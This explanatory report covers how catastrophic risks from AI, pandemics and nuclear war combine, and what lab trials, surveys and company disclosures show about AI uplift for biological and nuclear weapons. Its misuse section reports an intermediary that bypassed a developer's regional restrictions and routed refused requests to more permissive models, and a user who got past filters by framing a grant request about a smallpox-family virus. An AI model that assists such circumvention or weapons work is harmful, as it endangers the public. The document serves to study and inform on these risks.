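The chance of at least one catastrophe is 7.5%, which is the simple sum of 9% minus the 1.5 points it counted twice. Based on the three original figures alone, the total could be anywhere from 4%, if every nuclear war and pandemic were also an AI catastrophe, to 9%, if the three never overlapped. The usual assumption that the three are independent gives 8.7%, which is also too high.

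The next step is to work out how much of the total risk AI is responsible for. In the example, AI is involved in 4 percentage points of the risk, but an attacker who used a chatbot might have succeeded without one. If AI-assisted pandemics accounting for 0.4 points would have happened anyway, AI adds only 3.6 points, and the chance of at least one catastrophe without AI would have been 3.9%. It would then be true both that AI is involved in more than half of the risk and that more than half of the risk would exist without AI. Someone deciding whether to restrict AI needs the 3.6-point figure, while someone designing safeguards for chatbots might care about all the AI-assisted attacks.

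This calculation also leaves out catastrophes that AI prevents. If AI sped up vaccine development enough to lower the probability of a pandemic catastrophe by 0.5 points, its net effect in the example would fall to 3.1 points.

Published forecasts rarely separate these quantities. In the tournament, superforecasters gave separate estimates of catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes, which add up to 7.98%. The double counting described above would make the true total smaller than this sum, but their estimate for all causes was larger, at 9.05%. For extinction, the separate estimates add up to 0.47%, and the overall estimate was 1%. Some forecasters may have left room for dangers that nobody had listed. The figures are also medians, and adding medians does not generally give the median of the totals, because a different person may be in the middle for each question.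 The tournament's figures therefore can't show how much overlap its participants had in mind.

Estimating AI's effect directly avoids part of the problem. In the Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics, respondents estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic at baseline, then if AI reached a certain ability, and then if safeguards were also in place. The difference between the first two estimates is the risk AI adds, so nobody has to decide whether an AI-assisted epidemic belongs under "AI" or "biology".

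### When one catastrophe leads to another

The worked example treated each catastrophe as a separate event, but some dangers share a cause. A severe confrontation between great powers could make nuclear war more likely, revive biological weapons programmes and push states to use AI systems they had not tested properly. A nuclear war could also raise the odds of a pandemic by closing the laboratories and hospitals that would have contained an outbreak.

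These links have little effect on the chance of at least one catastrophe, but a large effect on the chance of several. Suppose nuclear war has a 3% chance and an engineered pandemic 2%. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.06%. If the chance of a pandemic is instead 10% after a nuclear war but still 2% overall, the chance of both is 0.3%, five times as high. The chance of at least one falls slightly, from 4.94% to 4.7%, because the two now occur together more often.

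Interactions between the risks matter most for extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh doubts that natural disease alone could wipe out humanity, but finds it plausible that a pandemic would contribute to extinction in combination with something else. He suggests that engineered pathogens, too, may be most dangerous in combination. Estimates that treat each risk on its own could therefore understate the chance of extinction, even if each estimate were correct.

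The links between the risks are difficult to measure. Willis and colleagues at RAND name interactions among hazards as one of four factors that will determine how global catastrophic risk changes, but they mainly assessed direct effects. They had high confidence that people can recover from events smaller than a catastrophe, but medium confidence in their understanding of recovery from a catastrophe and low confidence in their understanding of how one could lead to the collapse of civilisation. By low confidence they mean that new research could easily change their view, not that they think a collapse is improbable.

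### Why RAND avoided probabilities

Willis and colleagues at RAND did not centre their assessment on probabilities, partly because the evidence was so thin. Structured questioning of experts can sometimes make up for missing data, but the team thought it would fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. They added that experts can guess at the true chance of nuclear war but cannot know it.

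Their other reason was that people use probabilities to compare risks, and these risks come from very different processes. Supervolcanoes follow natural rhythms, pandemics have a long history that technology is now changing, and AI has never caused a catastrophe. Ranking them mainly by probability, the researchers wrote, "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They instead described, step by step, how each hazard could lead to disaster, which shows where someone could intervene and which steps scientists understand.

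The lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt comparisons of the three risks than the differences between the hazards. The tournament supports this for AI, where the experts' median estimate was more than five times the superforecasters' after months of argument. Doctors and insurers compare unlike risks every day, but they have plenty of data on each. The differences between the hazards therefore matter mostly because the evidence is also thin.

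### Attackers who adapt

Weapons add a problem that eruptions and asteroids don't have, because an attacker can change plans after seeing the defence. In 2008 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, criticised the federal bioterrorism risk assessment for treating the probabilities of attack as fixed. If a group could attack by either of two routes, each with a 1% chance, and the government blocks one, a model with fixed probabilities shows the risk falling from 2% to 1%. But if the group moves to the open route, the risk stays close to 2%. A useful model has to predict how the attacker will respond as well as how often attacks occur.

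Models of AI risk have the same weakness, according to Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Most current models describe one likely path of attack against one assumed defence, but attackers and defenders both adapt, sometimes within hours, and AI systems change every few months. Models could include these reactions, but each one adds more quantities to estimate.

In a leading method, from Murray and colleagues (2025), analysts choose a scenario, such as a particular kind of attacker with a particular target, and use past data to estimate how often such attacks start, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Experts then judge how an AI model's scores on ability tests should change each estimate. Finally, a computer draws thousands of possible values for each quantity and calculates a range of likely damage.

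Most such models assume that the steps are independent, which can lead to large errors. Suppose an attack has five steps and AI gives the attacker a 50% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. But an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. In the extreme case where success at one step guaranteed success at the rest, the chance would be 50%. Modelling these connections properly takes a lot of information, because five steps have ten pairs that might be linked, and ten steps have forty-five.

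The models also cover only the scenarios that somebody thought to include, so many of them probably give a lower bound on the risk. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check these models that way, because no AI catastrophe has happened and the models are meant to help prevent one. Analysts can still test whether a result changes greatly when they alter an uncertain input, or compare several models built on different assumptions. Those tests can expose a fragile model, but a model that passes them could still be wrong.

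Some researchers use language models in place of scarce human experts. Jackson and colleagues report promising agreement between the models' estimates and human ones, but warn that the method is circular when models assess systems of the same kind as themselves.

### Why decisions still need numbers

Decisions about preventing catastrophes depend on judgments of probability even when no one states them. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a programme to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. Based on expected losses alone, the programme is worth funding if it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. A government that rejects it on those grounds has judged that the cut would be smaller, even if no official wrote down a number, and writing it down would at least let other people challenge it.

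This is a good argument for rough probabilities, but it doesn't require precise ones or a grand total. The government needs to know whether the cut is above or below 0.01 points. Knowing whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% or 12% helps little with that unless the government also knows what the programme would do.

The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned in a similar way. When Hadshar and the Institute asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share, although superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI in their final answers. They may have thought AI risk was underfunded for its size, so an extra dollar would do more good there.

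Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree widely about the expected damage and still agree on which of three safeguards would help most. That agreement may be enough for a government choosing between safeguards. Certifying that a risk stays below a legal limit is much harder, because the regulator needs an upper bound on the risk and current models mostly provide lower bounds.

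## How much does AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Willis and colleagues at RAND expected AI to help a would-be bioterrorist only if a lack of information was holding the person back. Researchers have since tested this with people working at computers and, in one large trial, in a laboratory. They measure uplift, which is how much better someone does a harmful task with an AI model than with the means they already have, such as the internet. They have found large uplift on written questions about biology, but small and uncertain uplift in the laboratory. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

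### The stages of an attack

An attacker has to want mass harm, plan how to cause it, acquire materials and a place to work, produce a working weapon, and release it. Failure at any stage stops the attack or makes it much smaller, so the value of AI's help depends on which stages it helps with.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group already wants to attack. It has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 20% chance of acquiring what it needs, a 5% chance of producing the weapon and a 20% chance of releasing it effectively. Its overall chance of success is 0.1%. A chatbot that guaranteed a sound plan would only double that to 0.2%, while a tool that raised the chance of production from 5% to 50% would increase it tenfold, to 1%.

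AI has the least direct influence on intent, although Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* raises the possibility that economic upheaval could leave more people angry enough to want such weapons. Chatbots are most obviously useful for planning, because they can combine scattered sources into one answer. Biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the New York Times in April 2026 that several chatbots had given them detailed help with attack planning (summarised in SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said one chatbot gave him parts of a scenario that he hadn't thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm.

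Relman's account shows that a chatbot can produce alarming text for an expert who can judge it, but not that the plan would work or that a beginner could follow it.

At the acquisition stage, a chatbot might help someone organise purchases and outsource work, although suppliers can still refuse, and many companies that make DNA to order screen requests. Production could involve chatbots, specialised design software and laboratory robots. Researchers pay much less attention to release. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic preparedness non-profit, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people understand the operational side of bioweapons less well than the laboratory side. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and could have killed far more if it had not bungled the release.

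### Design tools and automated laboratories

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences. The best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Other tools propose new proteins or estimate what a mutation will do. Because design tools can propose things that have never existed, they could affect how bad the worst attack might be. Chatbots mostly restate what people already know, so they mainly affect how many people could attempt an attack.

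For now, most biological design tools take expertise to use. A writer for the publication Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein she or he only half remembered in AlphaFold's database and struggled to make sense of the results. AI agents may remove some of that difficulty. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people to ask an agent biological questions and the agent to run the specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Most design tools are open-source and have no safeguards.

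Developers have begun to treat the combination of an AI agent and a biological design tool as a risk of its own. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, argued in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that the two together may have abilities that do not appear when each is tested alone. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND called for targeted tests of agents' design abilities.

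The most striking result from design tools so far is the design of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Brian Hie, a researcher at Stanford, used an AI system called Evo to design one. A guest interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, described AI-designed bacteriophages that worked in the laboratory. He said that the most unusual differed by about 7% from anything known in nature, and that some outperformed the best natural ones.

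This is good evidence that AI can design a complete, working virus, at least a small one, but much weaker evidence about human pandemics. The designers were specialists who could make many candidates and see in a dish which ones killed bacteria. Nobody can as easily test whether a new virus would spread between people, and the human immune system is harder to overcome than a bacterium. The interviewee limited his claim to a very narrow part of biology.

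Automated laboratories could matter at the production stage, because a robot doesn't need a steady-handed operator. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested whether a language model could write instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine step in modern biology. The instructions contained errors at first, but the model corrected each one after the researchers showed it the error message. All three runs then produced the intended DNA. This shows that instructions written by a model can now control some of the physical work that people used to do by hand, but three successes at one routine step, with a suitable robot already in place, are far from automating a weapons project.

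### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people can't fully put into words, such as seeing at a glance that cells in a dish are unhealthy. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that it includes muscle memory and sense memory, which people pick up from mentors in the lab. If this is what most would-be attackers lack, a chatbot that could supply everything in the textbooks would help them only a little.

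Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* how scientists at a Russian institute designed a Soviet anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not make it until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local conditions then took another three years. Production took five years in all, and the result still differed from the original.

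Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, argues that many analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as tips that somebody could write down. In her account, some of it belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it. Some belongs to teams and is lost when they split up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work, so no single person can have all of it. Secret programmes are especially bad at building it up because hiding from the authorities hinders learning.

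The Soviet case is persuasive evidence about large programmes, but it may apply less well to a small group. Staff at Stepnogorsk were trying to reproduce a particular weapon on an industrial scale, whereas an attacker with a contagious pathogen might not need to make much of it. However, the Soviet staff were professionals with state support, and a small group would have neither advantage.

Tacit knowledge is also a hard idea to test, because an analyst can always say that anything AI has taught was never tacit. A more useful test is how often people with only written or spoken help succeed in a real laboratory.

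### Early tests on paper

The first experiments did not involve laboratory work. In a 2024 red-team study by RAND's Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, played attackers and drew up plans for a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. The models made little difference. Plans made with one scored slightly lower than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher. The plans had flaws serious enough that they would very probably have failed.

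The participants used the public versions of the models, which refused some requests. The study therefore measured the models and their safeguards together, and could not show how much the models would help someone who got around the safeguards. In the same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave participants a version of its model that refused fewer requests. Both groups did better with the model, the experts more so than the students, but the gains were less than one point on a ten-point scale and could have been due to chance.

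*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that chatbots available at the time did not meaningfully raise the risk compared with the internet. It added that access to information is only one part of what an attack requires, and that nobody had yet shown how better information would make an attack more likely. Much of the research still doesn't show this.

Expert opinion had shifted by January 2025, when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and specialists. The report also warned that much of the key evidence is secret and that laws often prohibit the most direct tests.

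### Scores on virology questions

Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover methods and troubleshooting experiments, topics on which a novice would otherwise need a mentor's advice. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialties, and the best AI models scored more than 40%.

The experts' low score reflects how hard the questions are. It doesn't mean virologists usually fail at their work, because in a laboratory they can repeat an experiment or ask a colleague. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge relevant to risk rather than the ability to make a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about a recent language model. The Beam team used only the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. A score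 on that subset doesn't measure how well a model can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment, which is often the help a beginner would need.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models did better alone than the novices did with them, probably because the novices ignored some good answers or asked poor questions.

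AI also helps trained biologists. In a 2026 planning exercise with 33 participants, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored 64% when using its Claude Mythos Preview and other models, against 37% with the internet alone. Graders considered no plan fully workable. Experts start closer to success than novices, so the same gain may matter more for them. Nobody appears to have published a trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory.

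### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so refusals were less of a problem than in the RAND study.

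The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for building a non-pathogenic virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the materials they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

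Hong and colleagues chose their main measure in advance. It was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance. A result like this, where the data don't show an effect, is often called null.

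The AI group did somewhat better in other ways. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those using the internet alone, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but reached it among people who had attended nearly all the sessions. The team also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them more people succeeded in the AI group than in the internet-only group.

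Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

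### How much the trial could have detected

The trial had too few participants, given how hard the tasks turned out to be. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few did that they later calculated the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore much stronger evidence against a dramatic effect from those models than against a moderate one.

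The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial did not test acquisition, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But they had only 156 hours each, about four working weeks, and no strong motivation to succeed beyond their pay and a bonus. A determined group could take a year and divide the work.

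The results on tacit knowledge are mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot, probably because aseptic technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. The AI group's belief that the models were helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be much harder, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Some skills that experts regard as tacit may be learnable from free videos and a few weeks of practice, with or without AI.

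The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders and had a representative on its advisory board. It might prefer a finding that its members' products are harmless, but the funders had no authority over the design and the team registered its main measure in advance, so the funders had little room to influence the main result.

### What was wrong with the chatbots' advice

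In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of what the participants asked the chatbots and what the chatbots answered. It concentrated on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA would fit together before they touched any equipment. A chatbot ought to be good at this step because it involves no manual skill.

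Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that only 29 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had a plan that could have worked. Of the others, 27 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four had used an unsuitable method. The original trial had counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, but many of those 56 had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong. Only 12 people succeeded, so the original count had made it look as if the rest failed because of clumsy laboratory work.

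Twelve of the 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done as well as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded, about twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right answer may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. Still, much of what had looked like missing tacit knowledge was wrong advice from the models.

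Their analysis weakens a popular reading of the trial, that chatbots cannot help people overcome a lack of laboratory skill. Laboratory skill is still a barrier, though, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

### Why the result may not hold for late-2026 models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. The improvement removes one known cause of failure, and the group expects later trials to find greater uplift.

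Participants in the trial's AI group typed questions into chatbots, and 40% of them never uploaded a picture for analysis. AI agents can now run biological software themselves, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI. Hong and colleagues cautioned against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with extra tools.

None of this proves that uplift is now large. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain on computer tests, while Hong and colleagues found perhaps a 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory, so a large gain on a computer test can mean very little in practice. Even with correct advice from a model, a person still has to recognise contamination and have the patience to start again. Only a new laboratory trial could settle the question, and no comparable trial with 2026 models seems to be public.

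A government or company that has to decide before such a trial has results could reasonably assume that uplift is higher than in 2025 and prepare accordingly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it turned on stricter protections because the model had done well on its tests, without waiting for proof that the model would help anyone build a weapon.

### Suspicious research on Claude

Experiments show what people could do with AI, but not what anyone is trying to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases involved biology, and Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes each of them.

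In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study how to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. They had reached Claude through an intermediary that bypassed Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed refused requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities.

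In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher off its most capable models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given only limited uplift, mostly in study design and data analysis. A third user's grant application concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The user got through the filters because the application was about weakening a virus, and Claude Opus 5 produced the whole application in about an hour. The remaining two cases concerned toxins, which the researchers presented mainly as possible medicines.

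Legitimate scientists do all these kinds of research, for example to recognise a dangerous strain early or to develop a vaccine. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it regards as adversaries, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian. It did not claim that Claude was making a biological attack imminent. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its suspicions. The Associated Press article *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and that it chose its most notable and novel cases. The cases therefore don't show how common such use is.

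Even so, all five cases differ from the scenario that most experiments test, in which a lone beginner asks a chatbot for a recipe. They involved people doing what looked like professional research, often with state support. People with laboratories and training already have much of the tacit knowledge that Hong's novices lacked, so a tool that saves them weeks of planning could matter more. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that only trusted researchers should have access to AI this capable, because Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons.

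### Falling barriers and rare attacks

People who worry most about AI and biology argue that very few people have both the wish to kill on a huge scale and the skill to do it with a pathogen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give the skill to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". As an invented example, if one person in a million had the wish, one in a thousand had the skill, and the two were unrelated, about eight people in the world would have both. If AI gave the skill to one person in ten, about 800 would.

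Those who are less worried point out that few people have attempted biological attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology infers that people with the relevant skills rarely want to use them for an attack. If attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, giving more people the skills would change little.

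The reply is that the record mostly covers people who had the skill but no motive. AI would change the position of groups with the motive but not the skill, such as Aum Shinrikyo. There is little historical evidence of how these groups would do with expert help, because they have never had it. This is a good reply, but the calculation above depends entirely on AI passing on the skill, and the 2025 trial suggests that it passed on rather little.

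Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would also question the skill. She points out that since the 1980s people have predicted that each new technique, from DNA synthesis to gene editing, would put biological weapons within reach of amateurs. In her view the predictions fail because designing an agent is only the first step. American and Soviet programmes lost whole projects to contamination or to agents that stopped working partway through, and an amateur would face the same problems at every later stage. Those who fear AI can answer that a chatbot, unlike earlier techniques, can at least try to diagnose its users' mistakes. That answer was weak in 2025, when chatbots' diagnoses were often wrong. It is stronger now, but it has still not been tested in the lab.

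Each side also suspects the other's incentives. Second Thoughts argues that advocacy groups tend to focus on worst cases, while the laboratory and security staff who know most rarely write in public. The secrecy described in the *International AI Safety Report* makes it hard for outsiders to know whether those staff are less worried than the advocacy groups.

The disagreement is partly about whether the number of attempted attacks or their success rate matters. The rarity of attacks is evidence about the number of attempts, while the experiments are evidence about the success rate. Someone could accept that attempts will stay rare and still worry about AI, because one successful attack with a contagious pathogen could kill millions. Forecasters who estimate the yearly chance of an AI-enabled epidemic have to make assumptions about both the number of attempts and their success rate.

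A trial that used current models and included trained biologists as well as novices would give direct evidence about the second quantity. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley proposes something similar, although she expects the results to reassure people. She wants bodies such as the US National Institutes of Health to work with scientists who already use AI and record where it helps them and where they get stuck.

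## Can AI help anyone acquire a nuclear weapon?

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains too little of the fissile kind, so a state has to either raise that share, which is called enrichment, or make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel. Both routes take large, expensive plants and years of specialist work. Ian Stewart, who directs the Washington office of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says in Global Security Review that AI cannot "magic up" fissile material and will not help states build nuclear weapons they could not otherwise build.

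Making the material is also the easiest step for outsiders to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that enrichment and plutonium extraction give off detectable emissions or need large facilities, while a state could assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. Monitoring therefore focuses on the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses accounting and inspections, known as nuclear safeguards (unrelated to safeguards on AI models), to check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civil plants.

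Bajema and Zarka (2025) write in *Revolution or Evolution?* that the basic science of nuclear weapons is simple and available in open literature, although crucial design details remain secret. A chatbot that explains nuclear physics therefore adds little, and its developers presumably had no access to the secret details when they trained it.

### What AI could do for a state

Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists as part of a year-long study of AI and weapons of mass destruction, funded by a US defence agency. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions, most of them from the United States and allied countries. The respondents broadly saw AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". The survey was small and recorded opinions, but the respondents' reasons are persuasive.

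AI could speed up simulations, help engineers troubleshoot enrichment and improve the manufacture of some non-nuclear parts. States that already have nuclear weapons would gain little from help with design, because they have refined their designs. A state starting from scratch has more to gain, but it lacks the secret data needed to train a good specialised model. It could use a public chatbot instead. However, chatbots make plausible mistakes that only a specialist would notice, and such a state is the least able to check for them.

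Such a state could try to steal the data. Bajema and Zarka warn that as nuclear establishments digitise their work and adopt AI, they give hackers more to steal, and that AI also makes hackers more capable. A stolen design could save the state years of mistakes, but the state would still need the fissile material.

AI might do more to weaken the material barrier by helping with procurement. It cannot enrich uranium, but it could help a state buy enrichment equipment by identifying suppliers or posing as a legitimate company. States have bought such equipment without AI, including through the network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which illicitly supplied nuclear technology to several countries.

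Allison and Herzog expect more from AI than Bajema and Zarka do. AI companies profit from models that are good at all of science, so nuclear competence could emerge as a by-product even though nobody sells software for designing bombs. Combined with newer manufacturing methods, AI could make a secret nuclear programme smaller and harder to detect. Montgomery (2025) thinks states will struggle to use AI in nuclear programmes, as they struggled with earlier technologies that required tacit knowledge and strong institutions. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is so widely used that most states will already have skilled users. That may be true, but using a chatbot well and running an enrichment plant require very different skills.

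### States with civil nuclear programmes

Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to produce fissile material but have not built a weapon. Engineering help matters less to these states, which are held back mostly by politics and the fear of discovery. The political scientist Vipin Narang describes three strategies for such a state: hedging, which means building up its abilities under a civil programme and putting off the decision; hiding a weapons programme; and sprinting openly for a weapon. If AI made hiding easier, some states that now hedge might try to hide a weapons programme instead.

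Allison and Herzog modelled the contest between concealing a nuclear programme and detecting one. Concealment starts with a score of 20 and detection with 50. Concealment improves smoothly as AI improves, while detection improves in occasional jumps, since governments have tended to upgrade it only after a crisis. As concealment catches up, a secret programme becomes more likely to escape notice. They assumed a 5% chance each year that some state makes a secret attempt, based on ten capable states with a 0.5% chance each.

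If AI improves concealment slowly, the model gives a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. If concealment doubles every seven months at first, the chance is 33%, or 76% if weak detection also tempts more states to try. Three large, early upgrades to detection reduce the 16% chance to almost nothing but barely change the 33% chance.

Allison and Herzog say their numbers are illustrations, and the alarming ones depend on two doubtful assumptions. The first is the seven-month doubling, which comes from the general pace of AI progress. Nobody has measured whether the ability to hide a nuclear plant grows at anything like that rate. The second is that AI can eventually hide the production of fissile material, which is the main point in dispute. The model caps the concealment score to allow for physical limits, but the cap is 120, while detection never rises above 82 even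 with all the upgrades.

### How AI helps find secret programmes

AI also helps people look for secret nuclear programmes. According to Allison and Herzog, the IAEA is applying machine learning to remote monitoring and inspections, and software can flag anomalies in its surveillance video. Intelligence agencies search trade, shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases. A buyer who uses AI to write convincing orders still leaves such records, which AI can help to search. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Global Security Review suggests that AI agents could check states' declarations against satellite images much faster than people can.

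Automatic detection from satellite images remains difficult because states deliberately disguise their sites. Agencies can also take years to adopt a promising tool because of concerns about sovereignty, commercial secrecy and reliability. Software can flag a suspicious building, but inspectors still need permission to enter it. The IAEA gained wider inspection powers after discovering in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a large programme from it, but those powers apply only in states that agree to them.

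### Groups without a state

Some terrorists have wanted nuclear weapons. Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist in November 2001 that al-Qaeda already had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent" (Bergen 2026, *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*). No evidence has emerged that it had a nuclear weapon.

A group like al-Qaeda couldn't build an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal fissile material or buy stolen material. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think such a group probably couldn't build a modern weapon, but might be able to build a crude device using public information if it had the material. Armed guards and fortified buildings protect most fissile material, so the main concern is whether AI could help someone get past them.

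Lackner and Kara worry most about AI models combining scattered public documents about nuclear plants, which could help an attacker choose a weak target and plan an attack. Attackers would probably still have to enter the plant, and some of the experts consulted doubted that the newest models add much to older software for searching data. An attacker could also use this help to sabotage a nuclear power plant, which could spread radiation over a large area without a nuclear explosion.

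The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) argues that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than testing what AI models know. The Forum's members have an interest in that conclusion, and the Forum paid for the workshops behind Lackner and Kara's paper. However, Bajema and Zarka, who had other funding, also treat access to nuclear material as the main barrier.

In the broadest experiment so far, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased Amazon model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. By their own count, they recruited 527 non-experts, about 135 of them for the nuclear scenario. Those participants played a smuggler with apocalyptic beliefs and a budget of $75,000, who had to obtain nuclear material and take it across a border.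 One group planned with the internet alone, another planned with the model, and a third planned with the internet and then revised their plans with the model on a second day. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones had involved AI.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if at least one score rose by a tenth of its scale or more, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new and revised plans. The nuclear plans did not meet this standard, although experts judged the model's teaching to be at expert level in 26% of nuclear cases. The chemical and biological plans did not meet it either.

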